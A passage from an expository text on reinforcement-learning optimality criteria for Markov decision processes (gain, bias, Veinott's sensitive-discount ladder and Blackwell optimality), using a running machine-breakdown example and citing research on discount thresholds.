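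Mathematicians have studied such jumps for decades as singular perturbations. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) reports that earlier work traced them mainly to a change in the rank of a coefficient matrix at the critical value. Here, the change occurs in $I - P$, whose rank for a finite chain is the number of states minus the number of recurrent classes. The rank therefore falls by one when B becomes a separate recurrent class.

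A trap can also cause a jump through the way into it. Suppose that a machine in W breaks with probability $\delta$ at every step, instead of facing a single gamble at the start. In the long run the process must enter B as often as it leaves, so $d(W)\,\delta = d(B)\,\varepsilon$, and the gain is

$$g = d(W) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta + \varepsilon}.$$

If repair is impossible, the gain is 1 at $\delta = 0$ and 0 for every $\delta$ above 0, however small. If the probabilities of breaking and of being repaired are both positive, the gain depends only on their ratio. For example, the gain is about 0.999 both for a machine that breaks once in a trillion steps and stays broken for a billion, and for one that breaks once in a thousand steps and takes one step to repair.

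*Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games* (Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton, 2013) examines the symmetric case, where each of two states switches to the other at the same rate. The process spends half its time in each state whenever that rate is positive, but never leaves its starting state when the rate is zero.

They then add discounting and let the leak shrink together with the discount rate $1-\gamma$. If the leak shrinks more slowly than the discount rate, the weights are again one half each. If it shrinks faster, the starting state has all the weight. If the two are equal, the weights tend to two thirds for the starting state and one third for the other. So a discounted objective has no jump at any fixed discount factor. Under it, a trap is effectively permanent to the extent that escape takes longer than the effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The designer has to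 choose that horizon, whereas the average reward always uses an infinite one.

The policy often sets these probabilities. If the agent in B can choose between repairing and waiting, then after a gamble a policy that repairs with probability 10⁻¹² per step has a gain of 1, while one that never repairs has a gain of 0.99. The gain is therefore discontinuous in the policy, which Grand-Clément and Petrik warn can make gradient-based methods inefficient. Lee and Ryu prove that this discontinuity arises only when a policy gives some action zero probability. They therefore restrict their search to policies that give every action a positive probability, as neural networks with the usual output layer do.

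This restriction makes the gain continuous, but it can exclude the only good policies. Suppose the agent in W has a button that breaks the machine beyond repair. Every policy in the restricted set eventually presses it and has a gain of 0, while a policy that never presses it has a gain of 1. Lee and Ryu's guarantee compares a policy only with others in the restricted set, so it can hold for a policy that is certain to destroy the machine.

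### Finding out which kind of MDP one has

A designer who wants to know whether these problems can arise might first check whether the MDP is unichain, but that check is NP-hard. Tsitsiklis proved this by turning a standard logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. In the MDP, the agent's choices in certain states represent the variables' values, and a policy with two recurrent classes exists exactly when a satisfying assignment does. A fast general test for the unichain condition would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody has a fast general method for solving it.

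The hardness result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives fast classification algorithms for MDPs with a state that some action makes absorbing, meaning the process stays there as long as the agent repeats that action. A machine that can break permanently has such a state. Tsitsiklis also points out that standard graph connectivity algorithms can easily check the weakly communicating condition, which determines whether the best gain can depend on the starting state.

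Both checks assume that the designer knows which transitions have a probability of exactly zero, and this is harder to establish. An observer would need to watch broken machines for about a trillion steps in total to have a good chance of seeing one repair at $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. Seeing none in a million steps is compatible with a gain of either 1 or 0.99 for Gamble. In a model written by hand, the answer may depend on whether the author entered a tiny number or left the entry blank.

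### An average that no single run has

Gamble's gain of 0.99 is an expectation over runs. The process ends in W with probability 0.99, in which case its average reward tends to 1, and in B with probability 0.01, in which case the average tends to 0. No run has a long-run average of 0.99. Here, taking the expectation first and then the limit, as in the definition of the gain, gives the same result as finding each run's long-run average and then taking the expectation.

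Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average along one endless run equals the average across many runs at a single step. They prove that these averages agree in the long run when the chain has a single recurrent class and does not move in a fixed cycle. If it does cycle, the average across runs may keep alternating from step to step, but every run still has the same long-run average. With several recurrent classes, the long-run average can differ between runs.

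The paper's opening example is a delivery robot that earns 90 points on a short route through a crowd, or 80 on a longer route around it. Each trip through the crowd has a 1 percent chance that somebody destroys the robot. The short route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

The example mostly shows the danger of looking at only one trip, although Baumann and colleagues use it to argue against maximising expected reward. Over 23 trips or more, the expected total is higher on the safe route. The short route's long-run average reward is 0, both in expectation and in almost every run, because the robot takes the risk again on every trip. In Gamble, the expected average differs from the average in individual runs because the agent takes the risk only once.

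Their second example is a stronger case against relying on expectations. A player stakes everything on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent per round, but the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5 percent, and nearly every player ends up close to zero. Each stake is the player's entire accumulated wealth, which has no upper limit, so no finite MDP describes the game. In a finite MDP, when the average reward of a single run differs from the expected average, the difference comes from the recurrent class in which the run settles.

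This gap matters less when there are many copies of the system. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) recommends the expectation for the aggregate behaviour of many instances, and the probability of a good run when particular executions matter. If a million independent machines each take the gamble, about 990,000 will end up working, so 0.99 describes the fleet well. It doesn't describe the result for the owner of a single power station, which will either work or fail.

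Maximising the gain can favour an action that risks permanent breakdown over a safe one. If Gamble's good outcome yielded a reward of 1.02 per step instead of 1, its gain would be 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, higher than Upgrade's. The agent would then accept a 1 percent chance of permanent breakdown to raise the ordinary reward by about 2 percent.

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two approaches by maximising the expected average among policies that keep a run's own average above a threshold with a required probability. One of its examples is an investor who wants the highest expected long-run profit with at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding a long-run loss. With a threshold of 0.5 in the running example, Gamble would meet a 95 percent requirement but not a 99.9 percent one. Either objective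 alone has an optimal stationary policy without randomness, but the combined problem can require both memory and randomness.

Such a guarantee protects a single run against permanent breakdown, but not against a very long temporary breakdown. If the process returns from B to W with a probability of one in a billion per step, almost every run of Gamble has a long-run average of exactly 1, including runs that are broken for their first billion steps. Gamble therefore meets any threshold up to 1 with probability 1.

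## Bias: counting the losses that the average drops

The gain loses every finite early loss when it divides by the number of steps. The bias skips the division. It subtracts the gain from the reward at each step and adds up what is left:

$$h^\pi(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t - g^\pi(s)\big) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

In the reduced example the gain is 1 after either action, so each step in W adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the sum and only the first step counts. The bias from S is 0 − 1 = −1 for Careful and −1,000,000 − 1 = −1,000,001 for Reckless, and the difference of 1,000,000 equals the loss.

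For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, this limit exists unless the chain moves in a fixed cycle. A machine that alternates between working, with a reward of 2, and repair, with a reward of 0, has a gain of 1. Starting from working order, its running sum of reward minus gain alternates between 1 and 0, so it has no limit. For such chains, Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, use the long-run average of the running sums, known as a Cesàro limit. This gives the machine a bias of 1/2 in working order and −1/2 in repair.

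### An equation for the bias

In practice one solves a set of linear equations instead of summing forever. Under a fixed policy, with $r$ as the vector of expected rewards and $P$ as the transition matrix,

$$g + h = r + Ph.$$

The bias of a state equals the next reward minus the gain, plus the expected bias of the next state. This is the second optimality equation from the multichain case, without the maximum because the policy is fixed.

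In W the equation becomes $1 + h(W) = 1 + h(W)$, which holds for any number. It therefore determines differences in $h$ between states that lead to the same class, but not the overall level, and each recurrent class has a level of its own. The condition $P^*h = 0$ settles the levels by requiring the bias to average zero over the long run in every class. Cao and Zhang reserve the word "bias" for the solution that meets this condition and call the others potentials. W is a class by itself, so $h(W) = 0$, and the equation in S then gives the two values above. The general solution is

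$$h = (I - P + P^*)^{-1}(r - g),$$

and the inverse always exists.

### What the bias says about total reward

Substituting the equation into itself $T$ times gives the expected total reward over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right] = T\,g(s) + h(s) - (P^T h)(s).$$

In a chain that does not cycle, the last term tends to $(P^*h)(s)$, which is 0. The expected total, plotted against $T$, therefore approaches a straight line with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept. Two policies with the same gain have parallel lines, and the gap between the lines is the difference in bias. The total after $T$ steps is $T - 1$ for Careful and $T - 1{,}000{,}001$ for Reckless, so the gap is a million from the first step on. If a chain cycles, the gap in total reward can keep oscillating, and the difference in bias is the average gap.

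Lines with different slopes cross sooner or later, and then the intercepts cannot rank the policies. The full example has an extreme case of this:

| Action in S | Gain | Bias from S |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | −1 |
| Reckless | 1 | −1,000,001 |
| Gamble | 0.99 | 9.01 |
| Upgrade | 1.001 | −1,000,001.001 |

Gamble has the worst gain but the best bias, while the action with the best gain has the worst bias. Gamble's bias is high because each policy's bias is measured relative to its own gain. A machine stuck in B earns 0 per step against a gain of 0, so its bias is 0, the same as that of a machine in perfect working order, and the loss from permanent breakdown appears only in the gain.

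### A trap that takes a billion steps to escape

Suppose again that the process returns from B to W with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, and leave Upgrade out. For any positive $\varepsilon$, Gamble ties with Careful on gain, but its bias depends on how long a breakdown lasts. In B the equation is

$$1 + h(B) = 0 + \varepsilon\, h(W) + (1 - \varepsilon)\, h(B),$$

and with $h(W) = 0$ it gives $h(B) = -1/\varepsilon$. The process spends $1/\varepsilon$ steps in B on average and falls short of the gain by 1 on each of them. Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, derives a general formula of this kind, which expresses the bias in any unichain process through mean first passage times, the expected numbers of steps it takes to get from one state to another.

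Gamble's bias from S is then

$$h(S) = 10 - 1 + 0.01 \times \left(-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) = 9 - \frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}.$$

Careful's is −1, so Gamble is better only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.001, meaning that the average breakdown lasts less than 1,000 steps.

| Chance of repair per step | Gamble's gain | Gamble's bias | Better action, by gain and then bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 8 | Gamble |
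| 0.001 | 1 | −1 | tie |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | −9,991 | Careful |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | −9,999,991 | Careful |
| 0 | 0.99 | 9.01 | Careful |

At $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, even Reckless, which is certain to lose a million, has a higher bias than Gamble. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, Gamble's bias falls without bound, but at exactly 0 it jumps back up to 9.01 and the gain drops by 0.01. Someone who compares only the biases will therefore prefer the permanent trap to the temporary one.

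### Bias optimality

This is why the bias serves only as a second step. A policy is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state. Denis (2019) notes in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that every finite MDP has at least one such policy. In the reduced example that policy is Careful, so the bias breaks the tie that made the gain underselective.

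The same comparison also handles large losses that never stop but become rarer. An agent that loses a million at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a gain of 1, but its running sum of surpluses falls without limit. Its bias is therefore minus infinity, and any stationary policy with a gain of 1 beats it.

In the full example, however, Upgrade is bias-optimal despite losing a million on the first day, because it is the only gain-optimal action. It would still be bias-optimal if V's reward per step exceeded W's by only a trillionth, although recovering the initial loss would then take 10¹⁸ steps. Bias optimality takes early losses into account only when comparing policies whose gains are exactly equal.

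Exact ties arise whenever a task ends. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, gives this as the main reason to want the stricter criterion: among policies that all reach a goal, it selects one with the highest total reward along the way. When a designer has estimated the rewards from noisy data, two different long-run regimes will hardly ever tie, so bias will rarely decide between them, but it can still rank different routes into the same regime.

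### Chains with no opening phase

If a process has a transient phase and then settles in one absorbing state, the bias-optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward before absorption. Lewis and Puterman warn that this interpretation is oversimplified. They find the meaning of the bias "not as transparent" when every state is recurrent or when different policies have different recurrent classes, because there is then no common opening phase over which to add up rewards.

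The earlier machine, whose two policies have the same gain, shows the difficulty. The fast policy earns 2 per working step and needs a repair after every one. The slow policy earns 1.5 per working step and needs a repair after half of them.

| Policy | Bias in working order | Bias in repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Slow | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The fast policy's bias is greater by 1/6 whichever state the machine starts in. Cao and Zhang (2005) prove in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes* that when every policy keeps revisiting every state, the biases of two gain-optimal policies differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the starting state. The difference therefore can't be a loss caused by starting in a bad state.

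Bias depends on when rewards arrive. Lewis and Puterman (2001), in *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, turn the search for the best bias into an average-cost minimisation problem, and use it to explain why the bias "implicitly discounts future rewards". Cao and Zhang arrive at the same kind of problem when all states are recurrent. If the bias of any gain-optimal policy is charged as a cost at each step, the gain-optimal policy with the lowest long-run average cost has the highest bias.

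If we use the slow policy's bias as the cost, each step in working order costs 1/3 and each step in repair costs −2/3. Under the slow policy, the process is in working order two thirds of the time, so the average cost is 0. Under the fast policy, it is in working order half of the time, so the average cost is −1/6, and the fast policy leads by 1/6. A state has a high bias when better-than-average rewards still lie ahead, so a process that spends little time in such states has, on the whole, already collected its rewards.

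If every reward in a stream arrives one step later and the first step gives no reward, the delayed total is always missing the original stream's latest reward. That reward equals the gain on average, so the bias falls by exactly the gain. Moving a single extra reward from step 1 to step 10 doesn't change the bias, because the totals agree from step 10 onwards. The bias therefore penalises delay only when the postponed rewards recur forever, since the agent then stays behind forever. It gives a one-time loss the same weight whenever it happens.

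Because of this equal weight, Reinhardt and colleagues, who favour discounting, accept bias optimality only as a way to break the many ties in gain. They write that the bias-optimal policy is unique "under some mild conditions". Those conditions must exclude some simple cases, since losing a million at step 1 and losing it at step 10 give the same gain and the same bias if nothing else differs. Stricter criteria, between bias optimality and Blackwell optimality, break that tie.

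Queues are the standard application. Haviv and Puterman (1998), in *Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems*, study an operator who admits customers to a single-server queue or turns them away. The gain-optimal policies that also satisfy the optimality equation admit customers until the queue reaches a fixed limit. At most two limits can tie, and if two do, they are consecutive and the larger one is bias-optimal. One would expect implicit discounting to favor the larger limit if customers pay on admission and the costs of a longer queue come later.

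### Computing a bias-optimal policy from a known model

An early method in operations research, *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem*, splits the task into three simple decision problems and solves each by linear programming or policy iteration, which means improving a policy round by round. Cao and Zhang derive a policy iteration method from a formula for the difference in bias between two policies with the same gain. Let the current policy have rewards $r$, transitions $P$ and bias $h$, and let a prime mark the new policy. Then

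$$h' - h = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (P')^t \big[(r' + P'h) - (r + Ph)\big] + (P')^*(P' - P)\,w.$$

The square bracket is the one-step advantage of the new action when the old bias is used to value everything that comes afterwards. The sum adds these advantages along the new policy's path. The vector $w$ solves $w = -h + Pw$ and has a long-run average of zero, so it measures the timing of the surpluses that make up $h$.

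Suppose the current policy is Gamble and the chance of repair is 10⁻⁶, so $h(B) = -10^6$. In S, $r + Ph$ is 10 − 10,000 = −9,990 for Gamble, 0 for Careful and −1,000,000 for Reckless. Switching to Careful has an advantage of 9,990 in S, which the process visits once. The last term is zero because the policies differ only in a transient state. Careful's bias is therefore 9,990 higher, which matches the difference between −1 and −9,991.

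The last term is needed to compare the two policies for the machine, because the bracket is zero. With the slow policy's bias, $r + Ph$ in working order is 4/3 for both policies. The slow policy's $w$ is −2/9 in working order and 4/9 in repair. From working order, the next state's expected $w$ is 4/9 under the fast policy and 1/9 under the slow one, a difference of 1/3. The fast policy is in working order half of the time, so its bias is higher by half of that difference, or 1/6. Both policies attain the maximum in both of the multichain optimality equations, so a method that used only those equations could return either policy.

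The full procedure is:

1. Start from any gain-optimal policy.
2. Solve the linear equations for its $h$ and $w$.
3. In each state, consider only the actions that keep the best achievable gain. Switch to one with a higher $r + Ph$, or with an equal $r + Ph$ and a higher expected $w$ in the next state. If there is none, keep the old action.
4. Repeat until no action changes.

Each round either raises the bias in some state, or leaves it unchanged and raises $w$, so no policy can come up twice. There are finitely many policies, so the procedure ends. Cao and Zhang prove that it ends at a bias-optimal policy, including in multichain MDPs.

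Mahadevan brought bias optimality into reinforcement learning in 1996 with a model-based algorithm. In an admission-control problem, the algorithm used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only the gain.

### Following the gradient

Listing all the states is impossible in large problems. The usual alternative is a policy gradient method, which gives the policy adjustable parameters and repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the objective. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, do this in two stages for unichain MDPs. The first stage raises the gain until its gradient is close to zero, at a gain of $\hat g$. The second maximises

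$$h(s_0) + \beta \log\big(g - \hat g + 1\big).$$

The logarithm is a barrier that equals 0 when the gain stays at $\hat g$ and falls towards minus infinity as the gain approaches $\hat g - 1$. The method is meant to shrink the weight $\beta$ each round.

They tested it on six problems with two to seven states. In three of these, every policy has the same gain. One is a two-by-two grid in which the agent loses 1 per move until it reaches the opposite corner, and each move goes astray with probability 0.1. All 16 deterministic policies have a gain of 0. The best ones take about 2.2 moves on average and the worst take 20, so their biases differ by 17.8.

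In the other three problems, only some policies are gain-optimal. The largest problem has 128 deterministic policies, and four of them share the top gain of 3.677. Their biases from the start state are −14.461, −9.461, −7.461 and −2.461, so only the policy with a bias of −2.461 is bias-optimal. Other policies have biases up to 15.871 but lower gains. When Dewanto and Gallagher maximised the bias alone in such problems, the resulting policy was not necessarily gain-optimal. Similarly, Gamble has the highest bias in the running example but is not gain-optimal.

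They ran the method from 1,681 starting points on each problem and compared the final bias with the best possible one. The method did better than discounted policy gradients when the discount factor was too low or, at 0.99999, too close to 1. When the discount factor was near the critical value, which a designer would not normally know, discounting did about as well as the method or slightly worse. Estimating the gradients from samples gave results reasonably close to those from exact calculation.

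This is evidence that the two-stage idea works on problems small enough to check by hand. Even the sampled runs used exact action values, and the policy had only two parameters. Unbiased gradient estimates also require knowing roughly how long the chain takes to settle. One long run visits transient states only a few times, so learning about early losses requires many restarts. A system that can make an irreversible mistake may not get those restarts.

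The barrier has its own weakness: it allows the gain to fall by up to one unit, and how much that matters depends on the scale of the rewards. The gains span roughly three to five units in the three problems with unequal gains, and in the running example one unit is the whole difference between a working machine and a broken one. At $\beta = 100$, the initial weight in those three problems, a drop of 0.01 in the gain lowers the objective by only about 1, which a policy with a bias 10 higher would more than offset. As $\beta$ shrinks, the same drop lowers the objective even less.

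### Losses at face value

The bias adds rewards without weighting them, so a profit can offset a disaster. Suppose the agent in S has a fifth action, Plunder, which does a million's worth of harm, brings in 1,000,001 and leads to W. Plunder's net reward is 1 and its bias is 0, compared with −1 for Careful. In the reduced example with Plunder added, the bias-optimal agent chooses Plunder. The bias is the same whether somebody loses a million on the first day and somebody else gains 1,000,001, or the first day is quiet and has a reward of 1.

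A small probability can offset a large loss in the same way. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lowers the bias by 1, as much as a certain loss of 1 does. With a repair chance of 0.01, Gamble is bias-optimal with a bias of 8, although one run in a hundred breaks down for an average of 100 steps.

Bias optimality also doesn't limit how much harm the chosen policy may do, because it only ranks the gain-optimal policies against one another. If one of them loses a billion at the start and the others lose more, the one that loses a billion is bias-optimal. A designer can see this loss by computing the bias, but the optimisation will not reject the policy or choose one with a slightly lower gain to avoid the loss.

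## Blackwell optimality and the ladder of criteria below it

Bias optimality still leaves ties, such as between losing a million at step 1 and losing it at step 10. Discounting breaks this tie because the later loss has a smaller weight at any discount factor γ below 1. A family of stricter criteria therefore compares discounted values as γ approaches 1.

### The discounted value near γ = 1

Write each reward as the gain plus a surplus, $r_t = g + (r_t - g)$. Discounted and summed, the gain part comes to $g(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = g/(1-\gamma)$. The surplus part tends to the bias as γ approaches 1, because all the weights tend to 1. What remains is a series of terms that vanish in the limit:

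$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g(s)}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + (1-\gamma)\,y_1(s) + (1-\gamma)^2\,y_2(s) + \cdots$$

For a given policy and state, the coefficients $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are fixed numbers. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the first two terms to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell and the full series to Arthur Veinott, who published it in 1969. Veinott wrote the series in powers of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which ranks policies the same way.

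In the running example, the expected reward is constant after the first step, so the series stops after two terms:

| Action in S | Discounted value | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ | γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1/(1−γ) − 1 | 99 | 999,999 | 9,999,999,999 |
| Reckless | 1/(1−γ) − 1,000,001 | −999,901 | −1 | 9,998,999,999 |
| Gamble | 0.99/(1−γ) + 9.01 | 108 | 990,009 | 9,900,000,009 |
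| Upgrade | 1.001/(1−γ) − 1,000,001.001 | −999,901 | 999 | 10,008,999,999 |

The best action changes twice as γ increases. Gamble is best up to γ = 1000/1001 (about 0.999), Careful from there to about 1 − 10⁻⁹, and Upgrade beyond that. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with the general result that, in a finite MDP, the discount factors divide into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout.

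### Veinott's ladder

Veinott turned the series into a sequence of criteria. A policy $\pi^*$ is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if for every policy $\pi$ and every start state $s$

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{v_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) - v_\gamma^{\pi}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^n} \;\ge\; 0.$$

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain in the limit, so the criterion is gain optimality. With n = 0, the formula leaves the difference in value unchanged. If the gains differ, the limit is plus or minus infinity, and the policy with the higher gain is better. If the gains are equal, the limit is the difference in bias, so the criterion is bias optimality. With n = 1, the formula divides the difference in value by 1 − γ, which keeps the next term of the series from vanishing.

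In general, the limit has the same sign as the difference between the two policies in the first term where they differ, counting only terms up to the n-th. The ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

The third rung, n = 1, breaks the tie between the two losses of a million. Their discounted values differ by $10^6(\gamma - \gamma^{10})$, which is close to $9 \times 10^6\,(1-\gamma)$ when γ is near 1. This difference tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so both losses give the same bias, but the difference divided by 1 − γ tends to nine million. A 1-discount-optimal policy therefore postpones an unavoidable loss.

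The rung after that compares how the losses are spread over time. Suppose one route into W causes a single loss of a million at step 10, and another causes half a million at step 9 and half a million at step 11. Both routes have the same total loss and the same average timing. The single loss is better by $500{,}000\,\gamma^9(1-\gamma)^2$, so the two routes tie up to n = 1 and separate at n = 2. Each further rung compares a finer detail of timing, and applies only when the routes tie on all the earlier rungs.

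Veinott proved that, for an MDP with K states, the ladder needs no rungs beyond n = K. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) put the last necessary rung at n = K − 2. They also prove that on the order of √K rungs are enough if all transitions are deterministic and the rewards have a fixed maximum size.

### Blackwell's criterion

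Blackwell introduced the criterion at the top of the ladder in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it maximises the discounted value from every state at that factor and at every higher factor below 1. Such a policy must be optimal for infinitely many objectives at once, so it isn't obvious that one exists.

In a finite MDP it always does. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise the proof:

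1. The value of a stationary policy solves the linear equations $v = r + \gamma P v$. Cramer's rule for linear equations gives each $v(s)$ as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials. It is either 0 for every γ or 0 at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many such crossings. The last one, $\bar\gamma$, lies below 1.
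4. Above $\bar\gamma$ no two values change places, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor above $\bar\gamma$ is optimal at all of them.

By the same argument, all Blackwell-optimal policies have equal values at every discount factor, not only near 1, because two ratios of polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. No further criterion based on discounted values can distinguish them. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore call Blackwell optimality the most selective criterion for MDPs.

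### No finite loss outweighs a difference in gain

The more selective criteria on the ladder only break ties, and the first comparison is always the gain. Suppose one policy's gain is higher than another's by $\varepsilon$ and its bias is lower by $L$. Its discounted value then exceeds the other's by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) - L$, plus terms that vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit while $L$ stays fixed, so the policy with the higher gain is better from some discount factor onwards, however large $L$ is.

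In the running example, the Blackwell-optimal action is Upgrade. The agent accepts a loss of 1,000,000 on the first day for an extra 0.001 per step. Against Careful, this pays off in discounted terms when

$$-10^6 + 0.001\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{1}{1+10^{-9}} \approx 1 - 10^{-9}.$$

If the loss were a trillion, the threshold would move to about 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and Upgrade would still be Blackwell-optimal. Every criterion in the ladder selects Upgrade because it has the higher gain, which already decides the comparison at n = −1. The stricter criteria correct the choice between Careful and Reckless, whose gains are equal, but they don't limit how much a policy may lose to raise the gain.

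If γ is read as the probability that the process survives each step, Upgrade is better than Careful only when the expected lifetime is more than about a billion steps. For a system with a one-in-a-million chance of ending at each step, Careful is better by almost a million in expected total reward.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Researchers often compute a policy with a discount factor "close to 1" and expect it to be optimal on average too. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a two-state example to show that no fixed discount factor guarantees this. An agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or take a loss of 1 once and then earn $\varepsilon$ per step forever. Taking the loss is Blackwell-optimal, but it is discounted-optimal only when $\gamma \geq 1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The example is a smaller version of Upgrade. The threshold approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, even with two states,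 two actions and no randomness.

They define the Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{bw}$, as the smallest number such that, at every discount factor above it, the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. In the running example it is $1/(1+10^{-9})$. They distinguish it from the discount factor above which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, which can be lower. In one of their examples, that threshold is 1/2, while $\gamma_{bw}$ is 3/4.

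A short stream of rewards reproduces these two numbers. Suppose one action yields −9, 42, −64 and 32 over four steps and the alternative yields nothing. The first action's discounted value is $(2\gamma - 1)(4\gamma - 3)^2$, which is positive for every γ above 1/2 except 3/4, where it is 0. The two actions tie there, so an algorithm can return the one that is not Blackwell-optimal. This happens only when γ is exactly 3/4, so it is more of a problem in proofs than in practice.

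A more practical danger is that the best action can change and then change back. Say a mine costs 3 to open, earns 10 at the next step and costs 8 to clean up at the step after that. Its discounted value is

$$-3 + 10\gamma - 8\gamma^2 = (2\gamma-1)(3-4\gamma),$$

which is positive only between 1/2 and 3/4. Leaving the ground alone is optimal below 1/2 and again above 3/4, and it is the Blackwell-optimal choice, since the mine loses 1 in total. A designer who raised γ from 0.55 to 0.7 and saw no change in the policy might conclude that it had settled, and would open the mine. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a Blackwell-optimal policy can be optimal on any number of separate intervals.

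A designer needs an upper bound on $\gamma_{bw}$. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one without assuming anything about recurrent classes. They treat each crossing as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at γ = 1, and apply a theorem on how close two roots of such a polynomial can be. Solving one discounted problem with γ above the bound gives a policy that is both Blackwell-optimal and gain-optimal, even in a multichain MDP.

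### How long the horizon may have to be

Allamigeon and colleagues sharpen this approach by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Their results also cover games in which two players take turns, with an MDP as the one-player case. Let K be the number of states, R the largest size of any reward when all rewards are whole numbers, and M the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They prove that

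$$\frac{\gamma_{bw}}{1-\gamma_{bw}} \;\le\; 4\,R\,M^{K-1}\binom{K+1}{\lfloor (K+1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), minus one step. The formula applies to the running example once all rewards are multiplied by 1,000 to make them whole numbers. Then R = 10⁹, M = 100 and K = 4, and the bound is 4 × 10¹⁶ steps, forty million times the true figure of 10⁹. Without Gamble and B, nothing is random, M = 1 and K = 3, and the bound is 2.4 × 10¹⁰ steps, 24 times the true figure.

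Some MDPs need the factor $M^{K-1}$. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the horizon must be at least $(2R-1)M^{K-1}$. If we change the signs so that higher rewards are better, the agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or make an attempt, for a reward of $-(2R-1)$. An attempt succeeds only if the process then advances K − 1 times in a row, each time with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. After a success, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With R = 1, M = 10 and ten states, success takes a billion attempts on average, each with a reward of −1.

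This example works like Upgrade, except that the loss is spread over many attempts. Waiting has a gain of 0 and trying has a gain of 1, so a designer who wants only gain optimality needs the same horizon.

Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result, published by Boros and colleagues in 2013, that the necessary horizon can grow exponentially, roughly like $2^{K/3}$, doubling with every three additional states. That result also holds for gain optimality, and its examples have random transitions in only one state.

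With deterministic transitions, gain optimality is much easier to guarantee. Zwick and Paterson proved in 1996 that a horizon of $8RK^3$ is always enough, and the new bound is $4R\binom{K+1}{3}$ when K is at least 5. For 100 states and rewards of at most 1, the two bounds are 8 million and about 667,000 steps. Blackwell optimality remains harder even without randomness. For rewards of a fixed size, some examples need a horizon that grows like $e^{c(K\log K)^{1/3}}$ for a constant c, while the best known sufficient horizon grows like $e^{c'\sqrt{K}\log K}$.

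How much a long horizon matters in practice depends on how one computes the policy. If the model is known exactly, linear programming remains efficient, because its running time depends on the number of digits in 1 − γ and not on the horizon itself. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to obtain an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data. But when the policy is learned from samples, some of the methods that Allamigeon and colleagues cite need a number of samples that grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, so a horizon ten times as long requires a thousand times as many samples.

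These are worst cases, and many MDPs have far lower thresholds. A high threshold makes computation harder, and it also indicates how far ahead one must look before the Blackwell-optimal policy is clearly the best. A designer who learns that γ must exceed 1 − 10⁻⁹ has reason to ask whether that policy suits a system that will run for a million steps.

### Comparing running totals instead

Overtaking optimality dispenses with the discount factor. Let $\sigma_T$ be the expected total reward of one policy over the first T steps minus that of another. The first policy overtakes the second if

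$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \sigma_T \ge 0,$$

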